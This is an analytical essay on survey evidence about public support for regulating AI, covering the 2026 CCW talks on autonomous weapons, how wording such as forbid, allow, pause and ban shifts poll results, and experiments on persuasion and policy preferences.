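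Horowitz and Maxey checked the categories using two surveys from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans to which research teams add their own questions. They found that moral conviction is common, that opponents' reasons vary, and that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

The first of these findings supports Carpenter and the third supports Horowitz. Both are possible because the table separates having a moral conviction from having a fixed opinion about a weapon, two ideas that their exchange had tied together. In 2016 Carpenter treated a moral view as something people hold until self-interest leads them to abandon it, and Horowitz treated changes in opinion as a sign that opinion had not yet formed. The person at the bottom left of the table has a firm moral conviction about civilians, and because of it she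 will change her mind about the weapon if the evidence on civilian deaths changes, so she fits neither description.

Under the Martens clause, the campaign's best evidence comes from people whose objection to autonomous weapons would survive any improvement in the technology. People who object because the weapons endanger civilians more than the alternatives do are good evidence only while that remains true. People who distrust software may be just as firm in their opposition, but it's doubtful that the clause counts such distrust as conscience. A campaigner who wants to use polls in a legal argument therefore needs to know how many people hold each kind of objection, which the total percentage opposed doesn't show. Repeating the polling outside the United States would also help.

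People's reasons for objecting also affect which rule would satisfy them. The government experts' draft of December 2025 would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and those whose effects an army cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would permit weapons that meet these conditions. Such rules address concerns about civilian deaths, but they would still allow machines to select human targets in some circumstances, which the most committed opponents reject.

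### Treaty talks in late 2026

As of December 2026, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and the parties to the CCW have not agreed to negotiate one. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and cited an earlier paper in which it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

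Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his account is not neutral, but the outcome he reports matches the news coverage. At about two in the morning, the draft still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

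The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide later whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

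Public conscience has a small place in these talks. In the December 2025 draft, the experts repeated the Martens clause among their general principles, in a section that also affirms that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. According to the draft's opening lines, the group had provisionally reached consensus on this wording, with the usual proviso that nothing is final until everything is agreed. Russia and the United States, both members of the group, apparently accept the phrase "dictates of public conscience" in a text that does not specify what those dictates are or mention polls.

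Governments have relied on the clause in earlier rounds of talks, and in 2018 Human Rights Watch listed compliance with it among governments' major concerns. By 2026 the talks had moved on to drafting. When the expert group opened its final session on 31 August, its chair dropped the general exchange of views, where a delegation might most naturally bring up public opinion. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records him telling delegates that their positions were largely known. The November disagreements that reached the press were about existing law, procedure and the word "negotiate". Appeals to public opinion came more from campaigners. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing issued before the conference, mentioned the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and added, "Public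 alarm is growing."

Public opinion in the countries that resisted a mandate has not always matched their governments' positions. In late 2018, most Russians on Ipsos' online panel opposed the use of autonomous weapons. Under a consensus rule, public opposition, whether measured in Russia or averaged across 26 countries, can affect a treaty only by changing the Russian government's position. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as states did with landmines in the 1990s. They could then adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

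## Regulate, slow, pause or ban: how the proposed measure changes support

In Geneva, changing "negotiate" to "elaborate" reduced what governments were committing to. Verbs also matter in polls, and they vary widely in questions about AI in general. Pollsters have asked Americans whether the government should regulate AI more, whether companies should slow down or pause, and whether there should be a ban on machines smarter than people.

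### Forbidding something and not allowing it

In 1941, Donald Rugg published the best-known experiment on a restrictive verb. Some Americans were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others were asked whether it should forbid them. Among people with an opinion, 75% were against allowing the speeches but only 54% were for forbidding them, according to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*. When Rugg included people with no opinion, the figures were 62% and 46%, so about one American in six would refuse to allow the speeches but would not forbid them. Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, according to Macmillan's textbook exercise *It Depends How You Ask*.

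Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s. By then far fewer Americans wanted to restrict such speeches, but their answers still differed greatly depending on whether the question used "forbid" or "allow". *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010) combines all the experiments since 1940 and finds that the effect is quite large on average but varies enormously from question to question. The strength of people's attitudes seems to explain some of this variation.

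Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, reports ten experiments on what people mean by their answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions. One explanation for the answers is that people with moderate views find both "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" too extreme, so they say no to whichever question they get. Holleman found that this only partly explains the answers, and that answers to "allow" questions also have vaguer meanings. Someone who says no to allowing a thing may want a criminal law against it, or may just not want to endorse it. A question that uses "forbid" or "ban" is therefore a better measure of how many people want a ban.

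No published experiment appears to have compared "forbid" with "not allow" in questions about AI. The choice of verb could have a large effect, because superintelligence is complicated and few people have strong views on it. If the gap were 16 points, as Rugg found, a poll in which 60% would not allow companies to build superintelligence would find only 44% in favour of forbidding it. But results from other subjects are a poor basis for a forecast, and polls on autonomous weapons give some reason to doubt that support would fall in this way. In the Netherlands, more people wanted a ban on these weapons than had said they opposed using them.

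The choice between "forbid" and "allow" may also affect how people respond to a campaign. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 655 people read arguments for and against barbecuing in public places, genetically modified organisms or euthanasia. People's views changed more when the question was whether to forbid something than when it was whether to allow it. In one experiment, people asked about forbidding also judged the two sides' arguments more evenly. If the same is true of AI, a debate about "banning" superintelligence would shift opinion more than a debate about "allowing" it, and the shift could be in either direction.

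### The six-month pause of 2023

In the spring of 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems. YouGov then ran a split test in April. It asked one group of Americans only whether they supported or opposed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 58% supported it. Support was 61% in a group that first read about the case for a pause and 60% in a group that read about both sides. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least for the wordings it tried.

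That conclusion is fair only for the wordings tested. Even with 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 4 points, so the test could have missed a small effect. All three versions also proposed the same measure, a temporary pause on some kinds of AI. The test shows that a short argument did not matter much, but it could not show how support would change if the pause were longer or covered more systems.

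Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about the same proposal later that month and estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. In the closest match, YouGov's version with both sides, 60% supported the pause, 21% opposed it and 19% took neither side. The neutral option is the obvious explanation for the lower support in the Rethink Priorities poll.

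| | YouGov, both sides | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 60% | 51% |
| Oppose | 21% | 25% |
| Neither | 19% | 24% |

The share who took neither side was only 5 points higher in the Rethink Priorities survey than in the YouGov poll. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, a middle option usually drew people from both sides roughly in proportion to their size. In the YouGov poll, 74% of the people who took a side (60/81) supported the pause. If the neutral option had been the only difference between the surveys, Rethink Priorities should have found about 56% support (0.74 × 76%). The neutral option would then explain about 4 points of the 9-point gap in support. It could explain more if some people YouGov counted as unsure would have opposed the pause in the other survey, while supporters moved to neutral. But a neutral option is unlikely to raise opposition, which was 4 points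 higher in the Rethink Priorities survey, so something else probably differed too.

Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral text caused the difference. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving a number, and that other leaders disagreed. The wording may have contributed, but in YouGov's experiment, mentioning the opposing view lowered support by only one point. The samples may also explain the difference, since Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 volunteers from Prolific and used a statistical model to estimate what the whole population thought.

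Pollsters can get quite different results even when their questions use nearly the same words. In the same survey, Rethink Priorities also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and estimated that 70% were in favour and 21% against. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% against. The 15-point gap in support is five times the largest difference between YouGov's three wordings.

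These results predate a shift in opinion about AI. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm than good. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives and 53% expected more harm. The questions differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. Nobody appears to have repeated YouGov's split test since. Later polls on a pause have each used a single wording, so they measure support but not how much it depends on the wording.

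### From regulation to stopping

Many recent polls ask about the speed of AI without proposing any measure. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, 71% of Americans said AI is moving too fast (Tech Newsday, 2026, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*), as did 64% in AP-NORC's October poll. Only half of registered voters said so in a September survey (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*), even though it was commissioned for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against.

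Questions that propose a measure range from more regulation in general to a complete stop. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes one of the most careful questions on regulation. It reports two waves of a University of Pennsylvania survey with a probability sample.

| Measure | Survey | Question, shortened | In favour | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
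| More regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Has the government done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI? | 68% (too little) | 22% about right, 8% too much |
| More regulation | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Is the government "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not"? | 74% (not enough) | 13% enough, 13% no answer |
| Safety standards | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% | 9% oppose |
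| Slow development | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Do you support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI? | Nearly 75% | |
| Pause | Verasight, summer 2025 | Do you favour a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks? | 67% | 17% not sure |
| Pause | Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Do you support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under 67% | |
| Stop | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which of four options on the pace of development is closest to your view? | 30% (stop until safety can be evaluated) | 47% slow down |

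In the table, support is highest for safety standards and falls as the measures get stricter, but strictness alone may not explain the pattern. The pollster, the date and the wording also change from row to row, often all at once, so the difference between two rows rarely has a single identifiable cause.

The two questions on regulation were asked at almost the same time and seem to ask the same thing, but their results differed. In its first wave, from mid-February to 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little and 26% thought it had done about the right amount. The Quinnipiac University Poll, published on 30 March, found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough, which logically means the same as doing too little. The most likely reason for the gap is that "about the right amount" gives people without strong views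 a comfortable answer. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) discusses the middle option and the treatment of "don't know" among the main features of a question that affect answers. The treatment of "don't know" also differed here, since 13% gave no answer in the Quinnipiac poll and only 1% in the Annenberg survey.

Both results show clear majorities for doing more, but neither shows what people want the government to do. Someone who thinks it has done too little may want nothing stricter than a label on AI-generated pictures. The same Annenberg respondents were much less certain whether the federal government or the states should take the lead; 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure.

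Questions about urgency are an even vaguer measure of support for restricting AI. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulations. A voter who wants the federal government to override strict state laws could also give that answer.

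Unlike most of the other surveys, the Annenberg survey can show whether individuals kept their views, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, about four months apart. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for building data centres nearby, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 would mean none. It was 0.66 for how often people said they used AI. Opinions about AI's impact were thus almost as stable as people's reports of their own behaviour, which would be very surprising if most respondents were making up answers on the spot. The Center does not give a correlation for the regulation question.

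The share who wanted more regulation rose from 65% to 68% between the waves, which is within the margin of error. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, so the survey could detect a real change. Support for regulation is also broad. In the summer, 80% of Democrats, 58% of Republicans and 63% of the heaviest users of AI said the government had done too little. In the first wave, 43% agreed even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

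Comparing questions within one survey rules out the pollster and the date as explanations for differences in support. In the 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 70% supported FDA-style regulation and 51% supported a pause. Some of that drop comes from the neutral option, which only the pause question seems to have offered. Among people who took a side, 77% supported regulation and 67% supported the pause. The Future of Life Institute's respondents were about 10 points less favourable to an immediate pause than to slow, heavily regulated development. A pause therefore drew less support than regulation, but in both surveys most people who took a side still backed it.

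### Acceptable measures and favourite measures

The drop is much steeper in the September Quinnipiac poll, from 86% for safety standards to 30% for stopping. Most of the difference comes from the question format. Respondents were asked whether they would accept safety standards, but on pace they had to pick the option they liked best. Someone who would accept safety standards, a slowdown or a pause counts as a supporter of all three when each has its own question, but of only one when they are in a single list.

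CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another September 2026 poll, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Because the two polls agree, the preference for slowing is unlikely to be a quirk of one questionnaire.

The list also helps to explain the large majorities for a pause in other polls. Suppose that opinion was the same in 2025 as in September 2026, and that everyone who would choose to stop development would also say yes to a pause. The Future of Life Institute's result of just under two-thirds would then consist of those 30% plus about 35% from the "slow down" group, which means that about three in four of that group would accept a pause if offered nothing milder. The assumption of unchanged opinion is doubtful, but the calculation shows how the same public could produce both 30% and 65%.

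The yes/no question would be the closer match if Congress voted only on a pause, and the list would be closer if it were choosing among several bills. Slowing is also the option on the list that is hardest to beat, assuming that each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite, in either direction. Everyone who wants to stop would then prefer a slowdown to anything looser, so slowing would have the support of at least 30 + 47 = 77% of the public against any looser option. It would also beat stopping, which is the favourite of only 30%. Political scientists call this the median voter result, and it makes slowing the best single summary of the Quinnipiac answers.

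Some Americans would accept slower AI development as a result of safety standards but aren't asking for a slowdown. Since 86% supported the standards and 77% chose to slow or stop, at least 9% supported the standards without choosing either.

A question with only two options can make a vague position look firm. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23% wanted them to develop it quickly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The answers add up to about 100% in both polls, so hardly anyone gave a middle answer. A person who is happy with the present speed but dislikes carelessness had to choose the cautious option. Both questions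 also attached reasons and drawbacks to the options, which makes it even harder to tell how many people wanted AI to slow down.

### Banning superintelligence

In a 2023 survey of Americans by the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies attitudes to digital minds, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which analyses data from that survey, separates "soft" measures such as slowing development from "strong" ones such as bans. People who saw more risk in AI or trusted the government more tended to favour both kinds, while people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of both.

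The institute presented the bans as statements to agree or disagree with, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, may have affected the answers. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) describes a test of this format in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. Half the respondents got an agree/disagree statement about women in politics, and the other half chose between two opposing views. The format affected the answers in 1974, and the effect generally reappeared in 1982.

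Nobody knows how much acquiescence there is in the Sentience Institute's figures, but the majority for a ban on smarter-than-human AI would disappear only if at least 26% of people agreed with whatever they read. A share of 18% would account for the whole gap between the March 2026 questions on lethal decisions. If 18% of the Sentience Institute's sample agreed automatically, then 45% had a real reason for supporting the ban, which is 55% of the remaining 82%. So the majority probably survives a correction for the format, though it may be narrow.

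A "ban" also need not be permanent. In October 2025 a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This is close to what other polls call a pause. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, reported that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. A headline could describe that group as supporting a ban or a delay, and each label would fit some of them.

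The length of a pause seems to make little difference to support. In 2023, between 58% and 61% of YouGov's respondents supported a six-month pause. In 2025, nearly two-thirds of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported one with no fixed end. People may have become more worried between the surveys, or they may pay little attention to the length. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning respondents to be asked about a pause lasting six months, five years or until scientists agree that the technology is safe.

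Someone would also have to judge whether the last of these conditions had been met. The Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of superhuman AI. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and the companies developing the technology came fourth. Many supporters of a pause might therefore object if AI companies could end it by certifying their own systems as safe.

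## Questions that describe harms, benefits and costs

In 2023, YouGov found that a short argument for a six-month pause in AI development hardly changed how many Americans supported it, with or without the case against. Other researchers have given people longer texts, up to the length of a news article, before asking about policy. These texts often change people's beliefs about AI substantially but have a much smaller effect on what people want the government to do.

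### Beliefs and policy views after reading about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans from the volunteer site Prolific. Some participants read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that if Google used AI for every search, it would consume as much electricity as Ireland. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100.

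| Change compared with the control group | Text on energy savings | Text on energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |

The text on energy use lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for regulation by only 5.4. Brodeur and colleagues also say in their summary that the positive text lowered support for regulation, which overstates the evidence. Support fell by 4.2 points, and chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.069). That misses the usual 5% threshold, even though the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the direction they predicted. The 5.4-point rise passes the same test (p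 = 0.027), but a two-sided test would double the p-value to 0.054, just above the threshold.

Views on regulation moved little, but not because people read the texts carelessly. When Brodeur and colleagues asked what the text had said about AI's impact on the environment, the average answer was above +70 among readers of the positive text and below −70 among readers of the negative one. The positive text probably had little effect because it had little bearing on the question. A person can believe that AI saves energy in office buildings and still want strict rules for AI companies' data centres. Support rose much more for the subsidy, which was for the kind of technology the text praised. The control group already averaged +42 on stricter rules, so many of the people the negative text might have persuaded probably favoured them to begin with.

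Participants who had read any of the texts rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. Apparently many had not thought much about the subject before. Brodeur and colleagues surveyed participants only once, so it is unclear whether their new opinions lasted.

Shorter texts have had smaller effects. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some respondents one sentence about how AI could solve many of the world's problems and others one about how it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence, 55% among those who read the frightening one, and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect, which fits Young and Carpenter's finding that reminders of the *Terminator* did not turn people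 against autonomous weapons.

In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment with mock news articles of just over 400 words. An article on AI's risks lowered readers' expectations of how AI would affect jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.2 points. An article on AI's benefits improved readers' expectations by 0.4 points but did not reduce the importance they gave to regulation.

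### Extinction warnings and present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more.

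This is good evidence that people do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a respondent can call every danger serious without having to choose between them, while a legislature has time for only a few bills. If extinction warnings do crowd out other concerns, the effect is more likely to appear when people have to rank dangers or divide a budget between them. More worry about catastrophe also need not mean more support for any particular rule, given the gap between beliefs and policy views in the other experiments.

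### A politician's speech, and opinions two months later

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) presented the arguments as speeches by an invented politician. The survey covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised not to let "misplaced fears" stop technology. In the pessimistic one, he or she predicted fewer jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. A balanced speech combined the two, and a control group read no speech. None of the speeches contained data on jobs.

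Battiston and colleagues then asked whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 64% of the control group said yes. The table shows how many percentage points each speech added or took away. The margin of error is about 4 points for a single country and 2.5 for all three together.

| Speech | United States | Germany | Italy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −5.7 | −2.4 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
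| Balanced | +2.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 | +4.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.3 | +2.7 | +10.8 | +6.7 |

The American result for the optimistic speech is the best sign in any of these experiments that praise for AI can reduce demand for government action. But the politician also argued against holding technology back, so the effect may not come from praise alone. The effect across all three countries is also fragile, because it is significant when the researchers adjust for characteristics such as age and occupation (p = 0.033) but not without these adjustments (p = 0.095). The rise in demand after the pessimistic speech is significant either way.

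The share of people who wanted intervention was 4 points higher after the balanced speech than in the control group. This does not show that hearing both sides makes people want more restriction, because politicians can intervene to promote AI as well as to restrain it, and the speaker promised to do both.

Answers about specific policies support this caution. When respondents chose from a list of nine policies, all three speeches slightly increased support for constraints on large technology companies, a category that included stronger regulation. Even the optimistic speech did so, although it made people less likely to say that politicians should intervene. Perhaps reading any speech about AI prompted people to select more policies.

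The speeches did not significantly change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology. But people who heard the pessimistic speech were 12 percentage points more likely than the control group to mention job losses when explaining their view on intervention. They seem to have been thinking more about workers in general than about themselves, so a poll that measured only personal worry would not have shown the reason for the change.

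Battiston and colleagues also offered respondents a choice of three petitions on Change.org, and 45% of the control group said they were willing to sign one. The pessimistic speech, which had increased demand for intervention the most, had no measurable effect on this share, while the other two speeches lowered it by 3 to 3.5 points. At the end of the survey, respondents got a link to the petition they had chosen, and only about 3% of the whole sample signed.

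About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again. The speeches no longer had a detectable effect on views about intervention (p = 0.80) or any specific policy. If the groups had kept their relative sizes, comparing the pessimistic group with the control group had an almost 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, but could easily have missed an effect half that size. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had also drawn people's attention elsewhere.

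Respondents who read a speech had to answer questions about its content correctly before they could continue the survey. Politicians cannot make voters pay that much attention. If the effect of a speech fades within two months despite this attention, a single campaign speech probably has little lasting influence on support for AI policy, though hearing the same message for months might have a lasting effect.

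### Safeguards or innovation

All of these experiments let people support a policy without giving anything up. A forced choice between two goals can make them weigh alternatives. In May 2026, a Fox News poll asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting public interests or promoting innovation. Balara reports that 80% chose protection and 19% chose innovation. Majorities of both Republicans (77%) and Democrats (83%) chose protection. Answers differed more by age, with 66% of voters under 30 and 88% of those 65 and over choosing protection.

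The choice was easier than it looks, because almost nobody opposes "public interests", and someone who expects AI to produce new medicines may think that innovation serves those interests. As Balara describes the options, neither included a drawback, such as a delay to a useful product. The result shows which goal voters rank first, but not how much innovation they would give up for protection. It also doesn't show that they want the government to take most of the responsibility. In the same poll, 54% thought the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for dealing with AI, and 51% thought the federal government should.

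### Varying several features of a rule at once

Real proposals differ in more than their goal. To estimate how much each feature matters, researchers can run a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare proposals with randomly varied features. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

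Every proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Its authors were either government authorities or technology firms.
- It would regulate AI at either the national or the international level.

Each person chose one proposal from each of nine pairs: three on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. Before each set of three, they read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

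A respondent might have to choose between a national safety rule written by governments and an international innovation rule written by firms. Her choice alone wouldn't show which of the three features decided it. But across about 128,000 pairs, safety proposals came from governments as often as from firms, and were national as often as international. If people chose safety proposals more often than innovation ones, the purpose (safety or innovation) must be the reason. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

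| Feature | All areas | Workplace | Policing | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rather than innovation | +12.5 | +12.1 | +11.8 | +13.7 |
| Governments rather than firms | +2.9 | +0.6 | +4.6 | +3.4 |
| International rather than national | +2.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the 0.6 for government authors in the workplace. The effects are also roughly additive. An innovation rule that firms write for one country would win about 41% of its comparisons, and an international safety rule that governments write would win about 59%.

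The 12.5 points understate how often safety beats innovation when the two compete directly. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose. When both were safety proposals, one won and the other lost, so safety proposals won exactly half the time in those pairs. Overall they won about 56% of the time. To reach that figure, they must have won about 61% of the pairs in which the other proposal favoured innovation:

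0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% ≈ 56%

This is a clear majority, but much smaller than the 80% who put protection first in the Fox News poll. Some of the gap must come from the other two features, which gave people reasons to choose a proposal whose purpose they liked less. Inattention probably contributed too. Thirty-nine percent of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents failed a fairly demanding attention check, and people picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. When people choose without considering the content, every result moves towards 50%. The two surveys also covered different populations, though Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety.

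Respondents chose between proposals and also rated each one from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply an average rating of about 4.5 for the least popular combination of features and 4.8 for the most popular. So the features affected which rule people preferred much more than whether they would accept one. The same difference between the measure people like most and the measures they would accept explained much of the gap between polls on safety standards and polls on stopping AI.

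The preference for safety appeared in all seven countries, although in China it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072). The other preferences varied more. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms to rules written by governments, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Americans had no clear preference about the level at which rules are made, which matches the Fox News poll, where 51% wanted the US to coordinate with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently.

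The survey may have created part of the preference for government authors. This preference was 4 points stronger in the second set of proposals, and 3 points stronger in the third, than in the first. Since it averaged 2.9 points over all three sets, it must have been only about half a point in the first. People seem to have formed the preference, or at least begun to act on it, while answering. The preference for safety did not change significantly between sets, so they more likely held it before the survey.

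Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach to AI, which emphasizes innovation, self-regulation and national rules, is out of line with what the public wants, including the American public. Their results support this well for the purpose of the rules, but less well for whether the rules should be national, on which Americans had no clear preference. The proposals also didn't mention costs, such as a yearly charge per household or a delay to new medical tools. Had they done so, the researchers could have estimated how large a cost people would accept before the 12.5-point advantage of safety disappeared.

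### Ten arguments before a recommendation

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions costs. This University of Maryland programme gave a 20-minute questionnaire to 1,202 adults from online volunteer panels. Respondents first read a briefing on what AI can do and why some people want to regulate it. They then read a proposal to test new AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or whether insurance covers a medical treatment. A program that failed the tests could not go into general use.

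Respondents then rated how convincing they found five arguments for the proposal and five against, which alternated. The percentages below combine "very" and "somewhat" convincing, with "very" alone in brackets.

| For testing | Convincing | Against testing | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | 83% (39%) | Testing would slow innovation and raise prices | 60% (20%) |
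| Companies cut corners to beat their competitors | 84% (40%) | Industry can test its products faster than government | 64% (22%) |
| AI errors have already harmed thousands of people | 84% (47%) | Existing laws already make companies liable | 62% (20%) |
| Insurers have used AI to deny valid claims | 82% (45%) | Harmful products drive customers away | 59% (19%) |
| Many AI programs treat some groups unfairly | 77% (33%) | Officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% (25%) |

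A majority found each of the ten arguments convincing. The argument that companies cut corners convinced 84%, and the argument that officials would bias the tests convinced 69%. Those shares add up to 153%, so at least 53% must have found both convincing. Whether people find an argument convincing is therefore a poor guide to which side they will take. The share who answered "very convincing" separates the two sides better, since it was higher for every argument for testing than for any argument against.

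The Program for Public Consultation asked for a recommendation only after this, and 79% of respondents favoured the proposal while 20% opposed it. Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. When respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% chose a number above 5, so at least 9% recommended a rule that they found no better than tolerable.

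This survey doesn't show whether support for testing fell as people read the counterarguments, because the researchers did not ask for a recommendation beforehand. Even if every respondent had favoured testing at the start, the ten arguments together cannot have reduced support by more than 21 points. Like YouGov's pause test, the survey therefore provides no evidence that ordinary counterarguments eliminate the majority for restrictions, although it could not have detected a fall of 10 points.

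The procedure may also have favoured the proposal. An argument for testing always came first, and the proposal itself compared the tests to those for new drugs, which most people accept. The arguments for testing were also more concrete. One described how an AI program had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud and some of them had then lost their homes. The arguments about cost gave no figure for how much prices would rise and no example of a product that testing would delay. An example such as a patient waiting for an AI tool that detects cancer might have made the case against testing more persuasive.

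### The argument about China

None of the five arguments against testing mentioned China, although opponents of strict AI rules in the United States often warn that such rules would let China take the lead. The closest argument came later in the questionnaire and opposed a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents read that countries that refused to sign would gain an advantage, and that the weapons might reduce civilian casualties and would keep soldiers safer. Sixty percent found this argument convincing, but the result does not show which of the three points convinced them. A large majority still wanted the US to work for the treaty.

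Fox News has come closer to testing the argument on civilian AI. About two in ten voters chose the less cautious option both in 2025, when that option mentioned staying ahead of China, and in 2026, when it did not. If mentioning China had a large effect, the 2025 figure should have been higher. But the polls were a year apart and the cautious options also differed, so the comparison could easily hide an effect of several points.

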